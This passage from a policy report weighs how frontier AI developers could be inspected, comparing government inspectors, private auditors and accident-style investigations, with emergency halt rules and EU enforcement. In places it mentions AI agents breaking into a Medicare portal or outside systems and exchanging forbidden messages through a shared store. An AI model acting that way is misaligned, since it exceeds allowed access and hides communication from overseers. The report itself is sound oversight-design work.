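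The GAO could investigate developers and report on them, but it probably could not order one to fix a model. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, and Congress can remove the GAO's head. Congress would also have to give the GAO a right to developers' training records, because the office normally examines federal agencies and their contractors. Congress has its own political interests, and a committee chairman might want investigators to concentrate on a company that had angered his party.

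A combination might work better than any of the four options alone. An executive agency or commission would do the inspections, and a small GAO team would have access to the same records. That team would repeat the search for secret loyalties and check whether the inspectors had ignored anything awkward for the president. More people would see the developers' secrets, but the GAO would need only a few specialists, who could work in the inspectors' secure rooms.

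### Hiring from the companies under inspection

Most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at one of the developers. A former OpenAI engineer would know which logs the company keeps and which manager would have seen a warning. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited such people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

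The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Congress has let the SEC and the bank regulators pay more and could do the same for an audit body, though the body would still pay less than the developers do. Some engineers have already earned enough to accept a lower salary, but they may still own shares in their former employers, and it is a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances. They would have to sell the shares, which can be difficult if the company is private, or stay out of any inspection that could change the shares' value. If they sell, the government can let them postpone the tax.

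Federal ethics rules also normally keep new employees off matters involving their former employer for the first year. A former OpenAI engineer could inspect Anthropic instead, but Anthropic might object to showing its methods to someone whose friends work for a rival. It might be better for the engineer to spend the first year developing inspection methods, training colleagues and helping interpret records, without visiting any company. The engineer could later advise the team inspecting OpenAI, while somebody else made the final judgement.

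The body could fill some gaps with temporary staff. Trump's June memorandum creates a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work, and an older law lets universities lend researchers to federal agencies. Temporary staff would be well suited to narrow questions, such as whether a particular replay of training is reliable. They would be a poor fit for resident inspection, because they would leave just as they had learned a company's systems, and anyone who planned to return to a developer should not see its competitors' secrets.

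Permanent staff would need some confidence that their jobs would last. An engineer who gives up shares and most of their salary to join the government takes a considerable risk, and CAISSI has lost two directors since April.

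## Dividing the work between government inspectors and private auditors

A government that struggles to hire engineers could leave some of the auditing to private organisations, which can pay more and start sooner. METR had six people working inside Anthropic within 33 days of Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists, opened in December 2025 and had hired ten people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). METR was quick partly because it already employed its evaluators, but a new public body would have to start by hiring, as the Tech Force did.

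### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, to check developers' safety claims much as accountants check their finances. Developers would stop "grading their own homework", and the public would not have to rely entirely on officials for technical skill and speed. Investors, insurers and business customers could also use the results. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences, so an AI audit would not be an unusual request.

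The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. No audit had gone beyond this level when the paper came out in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

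AAL-3 auditors would take even less for granted. AAL-4 auditors would check continuously and could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

An audit body would need something close to AAL-4 to confirm that a developer had declared all its training runs. Government powers would remove some obstacles, since an official with a warrant can enter rooms that the company did not offer to show. But a warrant does not make it easier to replay reinforcement learning or find a secret loyalty, so government inspectors would face many of the same technical limits as private auditors.

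The paper also proposes rules to keep auditors honest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and staff would wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, for example after the developer had retrained the model.

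Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if the law required such audits. They also know better than most people what developers refuse to show. The contributors do not claim that private audits could replace regulation, and they expect regulators to receive the full reports in some cases.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid awkward findings. This pressure would be unusually strong in frontier AI because the field has so few possible clients. An auditor paid equal fees by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left.

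On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. The brokers fund it, but those who deal with the public have to join, and it can fine them or ban them from the business.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Developers could take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to do so to offer their models in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary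 Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could work but worry about who would fund it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to many that soon failed. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts of interest by having more public than industry members on its board, but public members can also develop conflicts over time.

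Nguyen formerly ran AI work at the NSA, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. They and Duffy recommend that only funders outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, and organisations such as the research institute RAND would do the testing. Multi-year agreements would tie a company's payments to access to its models, so that it could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. The access would include models the company uses only internally, which Hassabis's pre-release review would miss.

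The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, instead of letting developers choose their own. An auditor could then displease a developer without losing its next assignment. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely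 to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

This is strong evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor. But the researchers made several changes at once, so the repeated measurements may explain much of the effect. Measuring smoke a second time is also far easier than repeating an audit of a training history. And the factories in Gujarat had to be audited, while an AI developer that expected bad results could decline to join the clearinghouse.

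The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, Trump v. Slaughter, concerned the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and a president could press its staff to assign a lenient auditor to a favoured developer. Assigning auditors by lottery, as in Gujarat, would give officials less influence over the choice.

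### Audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to get an independent private audit every year, starting in 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also covers what auditors may see, how long records must be kept and what must be made public. Developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, which gives the auditor a written standard to check them against.

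California has concentrated on the auditors. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

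A San Francisco developer with customers in Illinois would probably need a yearly audit under Illinois law, by an auditor on California's registry. The registry will list auditors, but their quality will depend on the standards that the working groups produce. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of these bills, does not mention any power for state officials to enter a company and repeat an auditor's work. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also stop states from adding their own audit duties.

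### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

- Controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and that prevent them from getting into computer systems they were not meant to enter.
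- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

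Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment company Schellman, points out that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then approves them. Her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that the accord leaves these matters undefined.

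The timetable agreed in December sets a deadline of the end of that month for the auditors and 31 January 2027 for the minimum standards for the controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to have it meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

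The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before agreeing on the minimum standards those auditors are supposed to apply. This may work in practice, since an auditor could spend January learning a company's systems. But an auditor already working for a developer may find it harder to object if the standards turn out to be weak.

It is less clear who will check the auditors. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Jay Clayton said in October that the first meeting of his Super Intelligence Force set out a "protocol and path" for making sure the companies carried out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That gives officials a reason to ask the companies about progress, but no legal right to see an auditor's evidence.

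The accord could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might ask why a developer that harmed somebody had no outside auditor when its competitors did. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring says may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. If a government agency wrote the standards, the companies would have less need to settle them among themselves.

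### The case for public inspectors

A government inspector who is refused access can go to a judge, while a private auditor can only complain, report the refusal, or resign. Congress could give private auditors a right of access, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers, but someone else would still have to enforce it. Private auditors also could not question an engineer under oath.

Public inspectors can use classified information more easily than private auditors can. For example, the government may know that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at a developer, and might not want to tell a private firm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a small group with clearances inside the intelligence services helps outside testers improve their tests without writing the tests for them. They also want rules set before testing starts on which results will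 be public, which only the developer will see, and which will be classified. Without such rules, they expect the share of results that are classified to grow.

Government inspectors do not need the developer to hire them again, which makes it easier for them to report problems but does not make them skilled at finding them. The SEC examined or investigated Bernard Madoff's firm five times between 1992 and 2008, after several detailed complaints, and missed the largest investment fraud in American history. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff were often inexperienced and had failed to confirm with independent sources that Madoff was buying the shares his clients thought he was buying for them. One request to the organisation that holds American shares could have exposed him. An AI inspector who accepted a developer's list of training runs without checking it against the developer's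 electricity bills would make much the same mistake.

Finally, there are few enough frontier developers that the government could inspect them itself. Perhaps half a dozen train the most capable models. The United States has thousands of listed companies, which is partly why it leaves auditing them to private accountants.

Opponents of a public inspectorate can reply that it would pay too little, react too slowly and obey the president. Congress could fix the pay. The regulator it created for company auditors is a nonprofit corporation outside the civil service, and for years paid its chairman more than $600,000 annually. That regulator also carried out its first limited inspections about a year after the law that created it, so public bodies are not always slow. Political control is harder to fix. A private auditor gives some protection against a president who wants a bad result hidden,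 because it has its own reputation to defend. But developers sell to the government, and one that feared losing contracts could press its auditor to cooperate with the White House.

### Officials inspect every developer

The government could do all the routine inspections itself, as it does at nuclear power plants. An inspector stationed at OpenAI might have seen the security team's record of the Medicare intrusion in August, four weeks before the company wrote to Australia.

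Direct inspection makes most sense if developers remain few and the main worry is that one of them is hiding something. It also suits a field without settled standards, because an inspector can pursue an odd result that isn't on any checklist. It becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. If cheaper chips let 40 companies train models above the 10^26 threshold, placing six inspectors at each would take 240 people, about eleven times as many as CAISSI's current budget would pay for. Direct inspection would also be a poor choice if the president could easily tell the inspectors what to find.

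### Officials check the private auditors

Private firms could instead do the audits, with officials accrediting the firms and repeating parts of their work. The United States adopted this system for company accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Accounting firms at the time mostly reviewed one another. Weeks after the collapse, Andersen announced that its rival Deloitte had examined its work and approved its quality controls.

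In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Audit firms must register with it before they can audit a listed company. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose individual audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. The PCAOB can fine or ban firms. Listed companies and brokers pay most of its costs through compulsory fees, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

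PCAOB inspectors found in 2023 that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 46 per cent of the audits inspected, and the figure fell to 39 per cent the next year. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better than this. Even so, accountants had these failures despite a century of practice and well-established rules, which AI auditors lack.

Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, from PCAOB employees and from people who had recently left the PCAOB to join KPMG. They then went back over some of those audits before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI audit body would also have to keep its selections secret, and its staff would get even better job offers from the firms they were checking.

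Politics has also affected this system. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. That summer the head of the PCAOB left at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

The PCAOB's method works because there are thousands of audits, and checking a sample of them keeps firms careful. With half a dozen developers and one audit a year at each, officials would re-examine nearly every audit. They would be doing much of the work of inspecting developers directly, but from the auditors' notes, which would contain nothing about logs the auditors never opened. Officials would therefore need the right to examine the developers' own records, especially where a law like the FRONTIER Act let a developer forbid its auditor to take notes.

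This division of labour would be more attractive if there were dozens of developers, several competent audit firms, and agreed methods that a second person could repeat. It would also help if a clearinghouse assigned the auditors, since officials would then have fewer biased audits to catch.

### Officials investigate when something goes wrong

The cheapest option is to leave routine audits to private firms and send in government investigators only after an incident, a tip or an alarming audit report. The FTC took a similar approach with Facebook. In 2011 the company settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy and agreed to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017.

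During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of Facebook users without their permission. The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018, after newspapers exposed this, and fined Facebook $5 billion the following year. The new settlement barred the assessor from relying mainly on what managers said, and it let the FTC approve and remove the assessor.

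Congress could make auditors more likely to report serious violations. Under American securities law, an auditor who discovers a serious illegal act and sees that managers are doing nothing about it must tell the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must do so within another day. A similar rule for AI would bring in government investigators even when the company preferred to handle a problem quietly.

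Investigation for cause would be reasonable if developers noticed incidents quickly and reported them honestly, and if the damage were usually repairable. It would also suit a government that could fund one good team but not permanent staff at every developer. The Medicare intrusion did little direct harm, but an investigator who waited for OpenAI's email to the Australian government would have started almost three months late, when routine deletion might already have removed the network logs from June.

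## From a finding to a consequence

Auditors, whether officials or private firms, will mostly find small discrepancies, such as a computing job with no listed owner or a log that ends too early. They then have to work out which ones matter, and somebody has to decide what the company must do about them.

### From a query to a final report

An inspector who notices a discrepancy would first send the company a written query that identifies the record and asks for an explanation by a fixed date. The query need not include everything the inspector knows. For example, if a storage log shows that someone copied the results of an unexplained job, the inspector can leave that out and see whether the company mentions it.

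Once the company has replied, inspectors can list the other records that should exist if its explanation is true, and ask to see them. They then have to state how sure they are. In Syria, the Joint Investigative Mechanism graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient. An audit body could use a similar scale and grade each claim separately. It might have overwhelming evidence that a training run took place but insufficient evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

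The company would then receive a draft report. It could correct factual errors and ask for redactions but not rewrite the conclusions, and the final report would include the company's reply. This stage needs a deadline. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq War took seven years and spent months waiting for responses from people it planned to criticise.

The final report could put each discrepancy into one of four groups.

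| Outcome | Evidence it needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical gap | Records from the time that support an innocent explanation | The company corrects its declaration |
| Unresolved question | A discrepancy that remains after inspectors have checked every record they can get | Inspectors keep it on an open list and return to it |
| Breach | A specific rule or promise, and independent records showing that the company broke it | An order to fix the problem, and possibly a fine |
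| Immediate danger | Credible signs that serious harm could happen before a normal inquiry ends | A short halt or restriction, which officials must then justify |

Officials can act on weaker evidence in an emergency because waiting could do more harm than a brief mistaken halt. But an unresolved question should not be treated as a breach just because it has stayed open for a long time. Governments made a similar mistake in 2003 by treating the UN inspectors' open questions about Iraq as signs of hidden weapons. Inspectors could reduce this risk by listing the innocent explanations they could not rule out.

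Companies will report gaps in their own paperwork more readily if they aren't punished for doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants to protect developers that find and correct errors in their own filings in good faith. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also proposes that the government never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

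### A nine-day job on 4,000 chips

Suppose inspectors discover that 4,000 H100 chips worked for nine days on a job the company never declared. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^24 operations:

4,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 777,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

That is about 1 per cent of the 10^26 threshold, far too little to train a frontier model from scratch but plenty to change an existing one. The inspectors therefore ask which checkpoint the job started from, what data it read and what happened to the results. They also order the company to preserve the related logs.

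The company replies that engineers were testing new networking software, that the test failed, and that they deleted the results. It says nobody declared the job because they didn't think of it as training. This is plausible, but a failed test should leave traces, such as error messages, a complaint to the supplier, or a note telling colleagues that the chips were free again. Nine days is also a long time to continue a test that isn't working. The inspectors check whether the chips' power use kept dropping, as it would if the job kept crashing, and they ask the engineers separately what went wrong.

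If the error messages and the supplier's records show the same fault on the same dates, the inspectors can treat the omission as a clerical error. The company adds the job to its declaration, and the inspectors check whether it left out other failed tests for the same reason.

But a routine deletion may have erased the logs, and the engineer in charge may have left. The inspectors could then report with confidence that the job ran, but not what it did. If the law required the company to keep those logs, deleting them was itself a breach.

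The outcome would be different if a storage log showed that a checkpoint from the job went to another team on the ninth day, and the parameters of a model the company later released closely resembled that checkpoint's. Both findings would contradict the company's reply. If the company had no good explanation, the inspectors would report a false declaration as a breach. They would need more evidence to show that anyone had lied, perhaps from the messages of the manager who signed the reply, because the manager may not have known what the other team had done.

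If a copy of that checkpoint was running inside the company and trying to break into outside systems, the inspectors should ask the company to shut it down that day, without waiting for a draft report. If the company refused, they should go to an official with the power to order the shutdown.

### The air-crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot punish anyone. It ends an investigation by determining the probable cause of an accident and recommending changes. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and manufacturers, grounded similar planes the next day. The NTSB took until June 2025 to determine that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the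 FAA's oversight of Boeing, which would have been harder for the FAA to do itself.

The NTSB cannot employ experts on every aircraft, so it invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to join an investigation as parties. The parties supply technical staff who work under the NTSB's investigators and see evidence as it comes in. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. Parties can suggest conclusions, but the NTSB does its own analysis.

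An AI audit body could use the NTSB's party system to get help from the engineers who built a model. But a party may have caused the accident, and it can use its place in the investigation to prepare a defence. The NTSB can punish a party only by restricting its role. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive discussed unpublished details with journalists.

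Boeing had no record of the work on the panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. Investigators still showed, partly from a photograph, that workers had put the panel back without its four bolts. AI inspectors may similarly be able to establish what happened to a model without finding out who did it.

The law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Investigators can testify about what they saw but can't give opinions on the cause. A similar rule for AI would let engineers speak more freely about causes, and people harmed by a model could still use the facts in court.

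The weakness of this design is that others can ignore the recommendations. The NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop trains in 1970, but Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The FAA can turn a recommendation about aircraft into a binding rule. Frontier AI has no equivalent federal regulator, so an audit body that could only recommend would depend on developers to follow its recommendations voluntarily.

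The US government has tried this approach with hacking incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, investigated the theft of the commerce secretary's email and blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. The company corrected its inaccurate public explanation of the theft only after the board repeatedly asked about it. But the board had no subpoena power, and no law established it. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

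### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, can order a developer to make changes as well as investigate it. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

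The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in turnover, and €15 million for a company with less than €500 million. Some of the smaller companies may have raised billions from investors, so even the maximum fine would hardly affect them, and an order to withdraw a model would worry them more.

Before it fines a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August 2026 and cover written replies, access to the file and time limits. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft rules also provided for interim measures in urgent cases.

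So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* puts the first formal requests on 24 August, though other accounts put them slightly later. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says some requests concerned security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

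Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine under these powers is publicly known. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also want officials to be able to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

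*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission may also have political reasons for caution, since President Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

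Fear of a fine, like fear of prosecution, can make a company's engineers less candid. An American audit body could reduce this problem by having one office establish the facts and another decide on penalties. The second office would probably have to seek those penalties in court. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury.

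### Emergency orders in two American proposals

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the attorney general would have to sue to collect fines. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. If the Medicare intrusion had qualified as a critical safety incident and OpenAI had reported it to the U.S. government on the day it wrote to Australia, the report would have been 26 days late, and the maximum fine would have been $26 million. A fine of $1 million a day is about a fifth of the daily revenue of the smallest company in the bill's top group, but less than 1 per cent for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

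A Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model. ARI also proposes emergency halts, but would involve a court much sooner.

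| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | The secretary of commerce | Senior officials in offices named by law |
| Grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| Length of the first order | Up to 45 days | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| Role of the courts | They can review a final order but normally not the first one | They decide whether the halt continues |
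| Longer halts | 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal | Length not specified |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have ten days to ask for a hearing on the first order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The government would have to show that it had adequate evidence, but the secretary would choose the hearing officer. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

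ARI would also keep a halt in force while the court considered it, but only for a fixed period. This gives companies better protection against a mistake, though a judge would have to understand difficult technical evidence within days. An audit body could help, because its inspectors would already know the company's systems and could explain the logs to the court.

The bill's orders would normally extend to modified versions of a model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs. To enforce this, officials would need the family tree that inspectors draw to show which models came from which.

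The agent that entered the Medicare portal would probably not have justified an emergency order, because the bill allows one only when the risk meets its definition of catastrophic. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI would deal with some of these cases by requiring companies to state in their safety frameworks when they will stop. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, development or release would pause until they settled it.

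### Restrictions without published criteria

American officials restricted models in 2026 without a law of this kind. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw two models under export controls, including Fable, then its latest. Soon afterwards, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, according to Dean Ball's essay *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional. Ball is a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan.

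Ball argues that the supposedly voluntary testing scheme of that month had become a "de facto" licensing system, and that nobody, including the officials who granted licences, knew the requirements for one. He expected that, without a standard, officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model. He adds that each week of delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. Developers also need experience with many users to improve safeguards, he argues. He fears that limiting the best models to a few powerful organisations would be dangerous in a democracy.

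Ball says the essay does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests he has ties to the company. However, he accepts that the government's safety concerns are serious. ARI, which wants stricter regulation, also criticises officials for blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". Ball's prediction that the answer would always be no was too pessimistic in at least one case, since the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June. But a company cannot learn from an approval what it must do next time unless officials explain the decision.

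The FRONTIER Act would require each emergency order to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. It would also bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could try to get around this by citing another reason, such as export policy, and a court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

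### Who should see the findings

The public should be able to read what inspectors examined, which rule the company broke, how confident the inspectors are, and what the company replied. The report can leave out parameters, training methods and unfixed security flaws. If a flaw causes a delay, the audit body could set a date for publishing the rest.

The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn for weeks that the government had stopped a model. Congressional committees would receive every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. They should also be able to see an audit body's full evidence on request, under the same security rules as the inspectors. Otherwise, they could not tell whether officials had softened a finding.

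An allied government needs to know quickly if a model has attacked computers in its country. Australia could have used the date of the Medicare intrusion, the flaw the agent exploited and a list of the files it opened, but it did not need to know how OpenAI trained the agent. Sharing more could be useful when two governments are investigating the same incident, but an ally may want to help its own AI companies.

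Rival developers should receive technical warnings, often without the name of the company concerned. If one company's agents had used a shared software store to exchange forbidden messages, engineers elsewhere could check their own stores the same day without seeing the first company's training data or graders' code.

### Appeals and corrections

A company should be able to challenge both a penalty and the finding behind it. In Europe, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. This is broader than review under the FRONTIER Act, where a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Thorough review can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for anti-competitive conduct in 2009, an EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission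 lost its final appeal in 2024. An AI model would be obsolete long before a case like that ended, so a court should hear challenges to halt orders before challenges to fines.

A critical report can damage a company even if no penalty follows. American courts generally refuse to review the NTSB's findings on probable cause because those findings have no direct legal effect. Parties can instead ask the NTSB to reconsider because of new evidence or a mistake. An AI audit body could offer the same right and have people who did not work on the original report examine the request. It should also let the company test the evidence, for example by repeating a training replay on different chips. Nuclear inspectors wrongly accused Iraq after contaminating their own samples, and a faulty replay could similarly mislead AI inspectors.

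In 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines jet near Hawaii and nine passengers died. The NTSB's first report concluded that damage to the locks had let the door open. Searchers then recovered the door from the Pacific, and in 1992 the NTSB issued a new report that blamed an electrical fault. The NTSB could correct itself because it still had the earlier evidence and was willing to admit publicly that it had been wrong.
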